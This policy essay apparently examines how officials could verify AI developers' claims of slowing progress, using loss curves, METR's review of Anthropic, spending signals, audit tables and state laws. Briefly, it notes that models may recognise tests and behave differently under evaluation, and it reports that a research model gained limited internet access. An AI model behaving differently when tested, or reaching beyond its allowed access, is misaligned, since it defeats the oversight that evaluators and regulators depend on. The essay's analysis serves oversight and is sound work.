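Pachocki linked specific loss values to capabilities. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He also admitted that publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. A developer that accepts this disadvantage deserves more credence than one that only gives an interview.

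Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Reducing the loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate, but takes less than one at the new rate.

This gives some belated support to Sutskever, who said in November 2024 that results from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that pre-training barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. But GPT-4.5, the only much larger model of that period, had a clearly lower loss, about 0.876. OpenAI's curve shows loss over time, while Sutskever's claim was about the effect of adding resources. The curve may have been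 flat partly because OpenAI had mostly stopped adding resources to pre-training.

The measurements are also open to doubt. OpenAI tested the models on its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that newer models might score better simply because developers train them on more code. OpenAI admits that its sample of text was small. A change in how a model divides text into tokens can also shift the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, with a total loss of 240. If one divides the page into 250 tokens and the other into 300, their losses per token are 0.96 and 0.80. That difference is as large as the whole improvement since GPT-4, and OpenAI changed its tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. But that earlier change can't explain a drop that began in 2026.

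### The same loss, a very different model

Anthropic replied on December 4 with Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed OpenAI's openness. Kaplan considered loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it, summarized in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026): loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, a developer can change the figure through its choice of training and test format, and a cap would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Only the slopes of the two companies' curves can be compared, because each company measured loss with its own code.

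Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, using Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, shows how much the first drawback matters.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, probably because OpenAI built them on much the same base. But o3 scored 22 points higher on the index, which is more than a year and a half of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. OpenAI achieved that gain after pre-training, mainly by teaching the model to reason. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored 12 points below o3. Epoch AI's version of the index gives similar figures, 128 for GPT-4o and 147 for o3, so the result doesn't depend on Anthropic's choice of tests. Anthropic's own models show the same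 pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

In April 2025, an OpenAI executive could truthfully have told a legislator that the company's new model was hardly better at predicting text than the one it had released eleven months earlier. A legislator who concluded that AI had stalled and so delayed new testing rules would have missed one of the largest jumps in capability on record. Officials who hear a claim about pre-training should therefore ask for the same model's scores on tests of what it can do.

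In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would remain if pre-training stopped improving. He took 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and separated the effect of lower perplexity from that of a later release date. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 index points per year. The best downloadable models' scores rose by 13.3 points per year, so about half of the progress (between 35 and 75 percent) would have continued without better pre-training. He measured perplexity on ordinary web text as well as code and got similar results, which weakens Ord's objection.

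Ivanov was cautious about applying this to the leading companies' models. If pre-training stalled, developers would move money and staff to other methods, which might improve faster or reach their own limits. But even at the low end of his range, a third of the progress would remain, so a complete plateau in pre-training would slow progress without stopping it.

The same distinction matters for Stanford's AI100 study, the November 2026 report in a series by panels of academics. Its finding that scaling is hitting limits, as Constantin summarizes it, seems to conflict with OpenAI's rapidly falling loss. Both could be right, because loss falls when a developer uses more computation and also when it uses computation more efficiently. If better algorithms account for most of the recent drop, as they might, returns to scale could be shrinking even as pre-training progress as a whole sped up. The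 study may also rest on evidence from before February 2026, which would have shown only the slow part of OpenAI's curve. In either case, the finding concerns only one way of improving models, and METR's results from the same month show that models were still improving quickly.

### What spending and hiring reveal

Developers' spending also indicates what they believe about progress. Anthropic's commitment to buy roughly $800 billion of computing would be odd if its managers privately thought that AI had stopped improving. Spending is especially useful evidence about internal models, which outsiders can't test, because managers presumably look at those models before they commit to a purchase.

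A developer that signed a five-year contract in 2025 has to keep paying in 2027 even if its research stalled in 2026. Its 2027 spending therefore reflects what it believed in 2025, so a regulator should look for new orders instead.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a developer privately believes in a broad plateau. Suppose also that 30 percent of developers with that belief would place a large new order anyway, to serve more customers or to keep up appearances, compared with 90 percent of other developers. If the developer places such an order, the regulator should lower the estimate to about 8 percent. Payments on an old contract are much weaker evidence. If 85 percent of developers that believe in a plateau would keep paying, compared with 98 percent of the others, continued payments should lower the estimate only to about 18 percent.

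If a developer places no new order, the same figures raise the estimate to 64 percent, which makes the developer look quite suspicious. But this assumes it could have placed one. An optimistic developer may also stop ordering when lenders grow nervous or chips are scarce, so a regulator should check whether its competitors have stopped too.

The same chips can train new models or serve existing customers, so a regulator should also ask how the developer divides them. A rising share for training and experiments would be much stronger evidence against a plateau than a rising total number of chips, though companies rarely publish this breakdown.

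Even sincere spending proves only that a company is confident. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid vast amounts of fiber-optic cable because they expected internet traffic to grow far faster than it did. Much of the cable went unused for years, and several of the companies went bankrupt. AI developers know more about their own models than those companies knew about future traffic, but a developer that orders chips for 2029 is betting on research nobody has done yet. Similar spending by several developers is also weaker evidence than it appears, because each may be spending mainly for fear of falling behind the others.

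Hiring reacts faster than construction, since a company can stop recruiting within weeks. A developer that lost faith in pre-training would probably stop advertising for specialists in it, and one that expected no more progress of any kind would hire salespeople instead of researchers. Job advertisements are easy to fake, but few people outside the industry read them closely, so a company has little reason to fake them. Hiring patterns have become harder to interpret, though. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so a laboratory that stops hiring researchers may have run out of ideas or may have found that its models can do their work.

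## How far can a developer's public statement differ from its inside evidence?

A company's spending and hiring give only hints of what its managers know. A better test is to compare its private evidence with what it told the public. METR did this at Anthropic in the fall of 2026, and its findings are relevant to an older dispute over whether AI insiders know enough to deserve special trust.

### The case against deference

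Narayanan and colleagues argued in December 2024 that developers have little advantage over outsiders in forecasting AI progress. They accepted that developers know how their unreleased models perform. But because many companies were close to the leading edge and some published their models and research, they estimated that insiders were ahead by "at most a few months", which hardly matters in a forecast three years ahead.

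They also didn't think expertise gave insiders much of an advantage. Universities have as many AI experts as companies do, and extending a trend line takes little technical knowledge. The outcome often depends on nontechnical factors, such as whether the public will tolerate experiments with self-driving cars on its streets. Insiders had hinted for years that outsiders would worry more if they had the companies' information. Whistleblowers later revealed new facts about OpenAI's safety procedures, but their fears about the models rested mostly on the same speculation as everyone else's.

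Insiders' commercial interests are a reason to trust them less. Sutskever, for example, promoted scaling when OpenAI needed to raise money, before his start-up gave him a reason to play it down. Narayanan and colleagues also suspected that o1 made it easier for companies in 2024 to admit trouble with larger models, because they could save face by saying they would switch to inference scaling.

This argument applies mainly to forecasts, and less strongly to statements about the present. A company's chief scientist may predict 2029 no better than a professor but still know far more about what the company's models did last month.

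### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's team was the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and held about fifteen interviews with staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly to analyze data.

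Anthropic showed METR its internal models' benchmark scores, its measurements of pre-training and reinforcement learning, and the amount of computing it used for each. It also shared its forecasts for a future model and its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it had expected.

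METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer them, so METR had to rely on Anthropic's test scores. If Anthropic had worked harder to get the best performance from its newest models than from older ones, progress would have looked faster than it was, and METR might not have noticed.

On November 5, METR published two reports. One reviewed a claim Anthropic had made in August. The other, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated how fast the company's models were improving by October.

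### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In August, Anthropic told the public in its *Risk Report* (2026) that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The report covered the models the company had by July 15.

Anthropic was less definite in the private version, which METR also read. Brinsa reports that the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a value of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

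The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate, but it probably led readers to guess too low. Someone who knew only that the speedup was significant and less than two might have guessed 1.5. Readers also couldn't tell how likely it was that the true speedup was above two. If the central estimate were 1.95, with a two-thirds chance that the true factor was within 0.3 of it, the chance that the factor was above two would be about 43 percent. Anthropic's suspicion that its estimate was too high would lower that figure, but even a one-in-three chance is much less certain than a plain "not yet" suggests.

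The factor of two mattered because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a capability threshold, which the company told investors in November it "may imminently meet". Anthropic planned to have several safeguards ready by the time it reached the threshold. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists them, including a central log of all critical AI development work, which AI would search for security threats and suspicious behavior, and ambitious research projects to protect Anthropic's systems from the best-resourced attackers. Mowshowitz thought the company was not close to finishing all of them. If so, it would have had a reason to prefer an answer below two.

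Anthropic calls the threshold a "potential early warning", so an answer above two would not have meant that disaster was near. It most fears a runaway process in which AI research done by AI increases the effective scale of AI development by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion within a year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

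Anthropic's August statement was therefore a claim about a threshold, not a plateau. The company said its research had sped up, and METR questioned only whether it had sped up enough to meet that threshold.

### Twice as fast, give or take a lot

Most of METR's team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They limited this conclusion to well-specified tasks and added that 1.3 times or three times the old pace would not have surprised them. AP (2026) summarized the finding more simply, writing that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

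Most of the evidence that METR could publish came from Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed. A model that starts to pass the hardest tasks will gain many points if those tasks are far harder than the rest, but few if they are only slightly harder. Under these assumptions, the estimates ranged from 1.1, barely an acceleration, to 2.9. METR said most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the index alone isn't enough to determine whether the true figure is close to two.

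When METR included models from all developers, it found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later speedup, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The choice of baseline can easily make this much difference. Suppose a company's score is now rising by 19 points a year. If it used to rise by 10, progress is 1.9 times as fast, but if the true earlier rate was 13.5, it is only 1.4 times as fast.

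None of this proves that Anthropic was wrong in August. METR's estimate describes October, while the risk report covered events only up to mid-July. METR also compared Anthropic's progress with Anthropic's own earlier pace, whereas Anthropic, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), had compared its research with how fast the same work would have gone without AI. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase by October. If progress had doubled, AI alone would have raised it by a factor of only about 1.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but it thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

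Anthropic could have cited a far more dramatic number from the same evidence. In informal Slack polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Writing an experiment's code faster doesn't shorten the training run that follows, and many quick experiments find nothing useful.

Cotra explained how a speedup of about ten times for researchers could produce one of only two times for the company's models. AI improves partly because developers use more computing for training and partly because they find better methods. If each had supplied half of past progress, doubling the total without adding computing any faster would require methods to improve three times as fast, which is near the top of Cotra's range. Researchers also need computing to try out their ideas, so she assumed a simple formula:

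rate of discovery = √(labor × computing for experiments)

If computing for experiments grows only as it did before, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much labor. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she put the necessary boost at perhaps ten times. The formula is only a rough guess at how research works, but it shows why a regulator who hears that AI has made a company "twice as fast" or "ten times as fast" should ask what got faster.

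### Models that outsiders never used

Part of the acceleration showed up only in internal models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic had published an estimate of about 1.7 in its documentation for one of its Haiku models. METR's newer internal data raised that estimate to about 1.9.

The change in the shape of the trend matters more than the extra 0.2. The newer unreleased models made a lasting change in pace look more likely, whereas someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with Claude Mythos and then gone back to its usual pace. If the pace has doubled, the next year should bring about two years' worth of progress at the old pace, rather than the one year's worth expected after a single jump.

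METR could also date each model from the day most of Anthropic's employees got to use it. Outsiders have to use the release date, which can make progress appear to slow when it hasn't. Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months, and each one scores five points higher than the last. Its best internal score rises by 15 points a year. If it releases the first model after one month, the second after two and the third after three, its releases will be five months apart, and its best public score will rise by only 12 points a year. A regulator would see progress slow by a fifth because the company waited longer to release each model.

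A model that the company never releases leaves an even larger gap in the public data. In August, Anthropic disclosed such a model, which it called Model 2. The company had no plan to release it but was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

The size of Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 depends on the test. On Anthropic's capabilities index, the lead was 1.5 points, which Mowshowitz estimated was about a month of progress. It was larger on CoBench, an internal test in which models try to find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85 percent. Mowshowitz guessed that the index understated Model 2 because Anthropic had built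 it for internal work without giving it a full range of general skills. If he is right, even a regulator with the index scores of every internal model could underestimate how much a model was helping to build the next one.

### The redacted evidence

METR's readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say where it had relied on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

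According to Cotra, the missing parts include METR's reasons for thinking AI was the main cause of the continued speedup. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow research again. Public benchmarks help least with these questions.

Anthropic said that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. Brinsa writes that METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and noted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

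Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, though a company that wanted to hide embarrassing results could give the same one. That possibility is less worrying because METR saw the redacted evidence and controlled its own conclusions. But if METR misread the evidence, outsiders can't correct the mistake. Misreading is a real risk because METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

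### Slant or uncertainty

The difference between Anthropic's two versions can look like a deliberate understatement. Anthropic left out of the public version the possibility that it had already passed two, which made the company look more safely below its own threshold. Competitors would not have learned how to go faster from the missing sentence, although they might have learned that Anthropic was further ahead than they thought.

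But the difference also has a good innocent explanation. A company that thinks a number is slightly below two, and probably an overestimate, can honestly summarize it as "not yet". People often leave out their doubts when they shorten a long analysis. Anthropic also let METR read both versions and publish a criticism of the difference, which would be an odd choice for a company trying to conceal it. The evidence isn't enough to determine what Anthropic intended.

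A company's stated evidence can be poor even when its conclusion is right. In an earlier review, in May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February risk report that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low, but found that Anthropic hadn't shown this. The company had relied on a small staff survey with badly framed questions and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

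Both reviews concern one unusually open company, so they can't show how often developers' public statements differ from what the developers know. Companies that refuse such access may have larger gaps between the two, or they may have none and only want to protect their secrets.

### What is left of the argument

Narayanan and colleagues were roughly right that insiders are only a few months ahead. On Anthropic's index, Model 2's lead was about a month, and METR published its findings less than three months after the risk report. But they were discussing forecasts several years ahead, while a regulator may have to decide whether to retest a company's models next quarter. A few months also matter more when progress is faster, because if the pace has doubled, a three-month lead contains as much progress as a six-month lead did before.

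Their view that insiders are guessing like everyone else has held up less well. Anthropic had measurements of its internal models and training that no outsider could have pieced together from competitors' published research. Well-informed outsiders had also expected much less acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial one. Anthropic publicly estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in late September. Anyone who dismissed that figure as a sales pitch before the share offering would have been further from METR's estimate than someone who believed it. Mowshowitz was surprised that the report surprised anyone, because people inside the companies had been saying the same thing loudly for months.

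Still, better data didn't give the insiders a clear answer. Researchers at Anthropic and METR looked at much of the same evidence, and both groups remained unsure how to combine it. The warning about self-interest also still applies, because Anthropic's public wording differed slightly from its private view in the direction that suited the company, and the difference fell right at the threshold.

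Officials therefore have good reason not to defer to developers, especially about the distant future. But they can't rely on public data alone either, because in this case it showed less acceleration than the inside evidence did.

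## What verification would make a plateau claim usable?

A plateau is harder to verify than the faster progress METR looked for at Anthropic, because faster progress leaves rising scores in a company's records. A repeatable success proves that a model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't get the model to show it. Flat scores may also mean that the developer left out a training run or withheld its strongest model. Nobody can rule out these possibilities completely, so verification should aim to make them unlikely enough for an official to rely on the claim.

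### Why failures prove so little

Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in 3 percent of its attempts. A tester who lets it try 20 times has a 54 percent chance of seeing only failures. An attacker who can let it try 200 times, and can recognize a success, is almost certain to get one. Even 100 failures in a row would be compatible with a success rate of nearly 3 percent.

More attempts don't help much if the testers set the model up badly, for instance without the kind of supporting software that raised scores in AISI's tests. People also find ways to get more out of a model after its release. For this reason, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers repeat their risk assessments when significant new information about a model's abilities emerges. A finding that a model is below a capability threshold therefore needs a date and a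 full description of the setup, and it goes out of date once testers know of a better setup.

A developer can also mislead by leaving out results, even if every result it reports is correct. Suppose it makes six large training runs. Three score 4, 3 and 3 points below the trend, and the others score 1, 2 and 4 points above it. If the developer reports only the disappointing runs, the average shortfall appears to be more than 3 points, but across all six runs it is half a point. Even that average understates the developer's progress, because it will drop the poor recipes and build its next model on the one that beat the trend by 4 points.

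Volkswagen's case shows how much a firm can distort the results of a test, even one that officials design. For several years it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognized the standard laboratory test, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year, then confessed in September 2015 after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 models without an explanation.

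An AI developer could make a model look less capable than it is without outright cheating. It could give testers a version tuned for low cost, or limit how long the model works on each question. Some models can also tell a test from ordinary use and may behave differently, whether or not anyone at the company intends it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers report how their internal models do on tests of this awareness. The test closest to ordinary use is to watch the model do real work for the company's own staff, with the tools they normally use.

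### What a checkable claim contains

A remark that progress is slowing gives an auditor nothing to check. The developer has to add five details:

- The method or capability it means. Otherwise it can defend a failed claim about overall capability by saying that it was only talking about pre-training.
- The measure, which must leave room for higher scores. A test that the best models already pass 97 percent of the time will show a plateau whatever happens.
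- The period, with a start and an end.
- The models covered. These should include internal models, and unfinished ones that staff already use.
- The result that would refute the claim. It should be larger than the likely measurement error, or luck will decide the verdict.

The developer should settle how it will measure a plateau before anyone looks at the results. Suppose AI is still improving, but each of 20 benchmarks has a 10 percent chance of looking flat over six months because of saturation or bad luck. If the benchmarks are independent, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one looks flat, so a developer that chooses its measure afterward can usually find a plateau to report.

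### The evidence each claim needs

| Claim | Evidence from the developer | Work for outsiders | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to one method have fallen | Every large run that used the method, including abandoned ones, with its computation and results | Refit the trend to all the runs and remeasure some results | The best recent runs improved as much as the old trend predicted |
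| Overall capability is rising more slowly | Scores for all models, dated by first staff use | Retest old and new models with equal effort | The best internal model improved at the old rate |
| One method is taking over from another | Spending and gains for each method | Compare models that differ in only one stage of training | The old method still supplies most of the gains |
| A model is below a capability threshold | The model itself, including a version without refusals | Try hard to reach the threshold, with tools and extra training | One repeatable success at that level |
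| The developer is slowing down by choice | Computing records, and the plans it made before the announcement | Check where the chips went | The same work continued, or a shortage forced the delay |

The best way for an auditor to check whether a list of training runs is complete is to compare it with the company's total computing. A developer has a limited number of chips and knows how long each one was busy. If the listed runs and serving customers don't account for most of those hours, something is probably missing from the list. Electricity use and bills from cloud companies offer a further check because the developer doesn't produce those records itself.

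To verify claims about pre-training, auditors need a measure of loss that doesn't depend on how a model divides text into tokens, such as total loss divided by the number of characters. If two models each have a total loss of 240 on a 1,200-character page, both score 0.20 per character, however many tokens each one used. The auditor should also choose the text and keep it secret so that the developer can't train on it.

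A claim about overall capability requires engineers to put equal effort into getting the best out of older and newer models. If they spent two months on January's model and two days on June's, June's will look worse than it is.

Testers who want to know whether a model is below a capability threshold need a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. Developers train most public models to refuse them, so when a public model refuses to help with a weapon, testers learn about its safeguards but little about its ability.

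### One claim from podcast to finding

Suppose the chief executive of an invented developer, Larkspur, says on a podcast in July 2027 that its models aren't improving as they used to. Officials ask what he meant, and after some correspondence Larkspur settles on a claim that an auditor can test. It says its best model, released or internal, gained no more than 3 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index from January 1 to June 30, compared with 7 points in the previous six months. By Larkspur's own figures, its best model scored 160 in January and 162 in June, so the claim seems to hold.

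The auditor starts with the computing records. Larkspur's chips ran for 400 million hours in those six months. The listed training runs used 250 million hours and customers used 110 million, which leaves 40 million unexplained. Engineers say they spent those hours on reinforcement learning for another internal model. Larkspur had left that model off the list because its training wasn't finished, but staff had been using it since June 10, so the claim covers it.

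The auditor then tests all three models with the same tools, number of attempts and preparation time.

| Model | Larkspur's score | Auditor's score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in January | 160 | 161 |
| Best listed model in June | 162 | 163 |
| Unlisted internal model | None given | 167 |

Each of the auditor's scores could be about 1.5 points too high or too low. The uncertainty in the difference between two scores is then √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1 points. The unlisted model gained 6 points, so its true gain is probably between 3.9 and 8.1. That whole range is above 3, so the auditor reports that the claim is false.

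Without the unlisted model, the auditor would have had to find the evidence inconclusive, even though Larkspur's own scores seemed to support its claim. The listed model gained 2 points, but with an error of 2.1, its true gain might have been as much as 4.1. More test questions would have narrowed that range.

The finding doesn't show that the chief executive lied, since he may have been thinking only of finished models. The auditor's published finding needs to include the claim, the verdict, the size of the gain and the fact that a model was missing from the list, but not how Larkspur trained that model.

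### What officials and auditors can see in December 2026

No existing arrangement would produce a finding like Larkspur's as a matter of course. The table compares the main ones.

| Arrangement | Who sees what | Who can redact or delay | Penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A state office gets confidential summaries of risks from internal use; the public gets a report with each release | The developer can redact what it publishes and choose another reasonable schedule for the summaries | Up to $1 million, if the statement concerns catastrophic risk or the developer's own safety framework |
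| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Much the same, with a different state office | The developer can redact what it publishes, but the office must agree to any other schedule | The same, rising to $3 million for later violations |
| EU code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office gets a report on each of the riskiest models by its release | The developer can briefly delay the full report, and redact it where national security law requires | Under the AI Act, up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
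| White House Accord | Each company's own auditor | Apparently a matter for the company and its auditor | No legal penalty |
| Anthropic's evaluators | Six METR employees get access much like that of staff; other evaluators get less | Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto METR's reports | None announced |
| OpenAI's assessors | Four organizations, each within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | None announced |

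California's summaries could easily contain nothing about a plateau. The law, which AGORA reproduces, would let a developer comply by describing its safeguards without giving any capability scores, and it does not entitle the office to inspect the records behind the summary. A developer must publish a report only when it makes a model available to outsiders, so it need not publish one for a model it keeps in-house. The law's redaction rule would help a later investigation, because a developer that redacts a published document must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can and keep the full version for five years.

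California's legislators considered stronger rules. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed a provision on risk assessments for internal models, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. An earlier draft would have required a yearly audit by an outside firm, starting in 2030, to check whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to another analysis by the committee.

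New York gives officials somewhat more control. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a developer needs the office's agreement to report less often than every three months, so it can't lengthen the interval on its own by claiming a plateau. The office may also pass the summaries to other government bodies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the Department of Financial Services' broad rulemaking powers, which the department could perhaps use to ask for more detail. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) lists a separate penalty of $1,000 a day for false information that a developer fails to correct in its registration. The registration covers the developer's ownership and contact details, not what its models can do.

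New York may not have enough staff to use these powers soon. The new office made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). On November 17, the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

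Illinois has gone furthest among the states. Its July 2026 law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this requirement as a significant step beyond California and New York. But the audits don't begin until January 1, 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The auditors, who check compliance, may also never examine whether a developer's remark about slowing progress was true.

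In California and New York, a false claim that a model is below a capability threshold would probably count as a statement about catastrophic risk, unlike a false remark about pre-training.

The EU can fine a company up to 3 percent of its turnover. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum. The fine applies to misleading answers to the Commission's formal requests for information, not to claims made on a podcast. Officials who want to rely on a plateau claim should therefore ask the company to repeat it in a formal reply. As Charnock and colleagues point out, the code of practice asks developers to describe how they use a model, including to develop or evaluate other models, but neither the code nor SB 53 specifies what they should disclose about internal use. The code's reports are also due at release, so a model used only internally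 may never need one.

The White House Accord, which six companies signed in September, is voluntary. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes its four layers as safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The companies have since agreed to hire auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place a month later. But Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. In June, an executive order asked developers to give the government access to advanced models for a month before release, down from 90 days in a draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order focuses on cybersecurity,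 and access before release doesn't help with models that a company never plans to release.

Agreements between developers and evaluators come closest to the verification a plateau claim needs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced similar agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. However, the agreed scope can seriously limit what evaluators see. For example, an assessor admitted to study OpenAI's safeguards may have no right to see a list of training runs.

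### Employees who know about the missing run

Employees are most likely to notice that a training run is missing from the list. California forbids developers to silence certain employees or retaliate against them for reporting to the attorney general or federal authorities. But the new protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if they have good reason to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. A pre-training researcher who knows that her employer's plateau claim is false would often meet neither condition. The state's general whistleblower law would still protect her if she reported a breach of some other law.

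Legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protection, according to the California committee's analysis. New York left whistleblower protection out of its final act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Illinois included it, along with confidential reporting channels, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. For such protection to be useful against false plateau claims, a legislature would have to cover anyone, whatever their job, who reports that a company misled a regulator about its models' abilities.

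### A proposal for internal models

Charnock and colleagues list what developers should disclose about the models they use for their own research and operations. Several items would help a regulator judge a plateau claim:

- How the internal models are related to the public ones, and where their abilities differ.
- How they score on a few public benchmarks for software work and AI research.
- What share of the computation used to run models inside the company goes to internal models instead of public ones.

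They suggest that developers report new scores with each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. This would catch a model like Larkspur's within three months. The proposal's weak point is its benchmarks. They admit that the two they name, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, may be close to saturation for the best models, in which case the reports would soon show a plateau that didn't exist. The list also contains no record of training runs, because its purpose is to show whether internal use is safe. Regulators who wanted to check claims about returns to a method would have to add one.

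### Checking a deliberate pause

A developer that says it is deliberately slowing down is making a claim about its own conduct. That claim is in one respect easier to check than a claim about a plateau, because training occupies thousands of chips and leaves detailed records. OpenAI made two such claims in 2026. In August, Axios reported that the company had announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes another pause, from September 20 to October 1, in training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

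Test scores can't confirm pauses this short because, at 14 index points a year, eleven days of progress amount to about 0.4 points, far too little to measure. An auditor would need the computing records for those days and an exact account of which work OpenAI had meant to stop. The company could pause some reinforcement learning and move the idle chips to pre-training, so the auditor would also have to find out how those chips were used.

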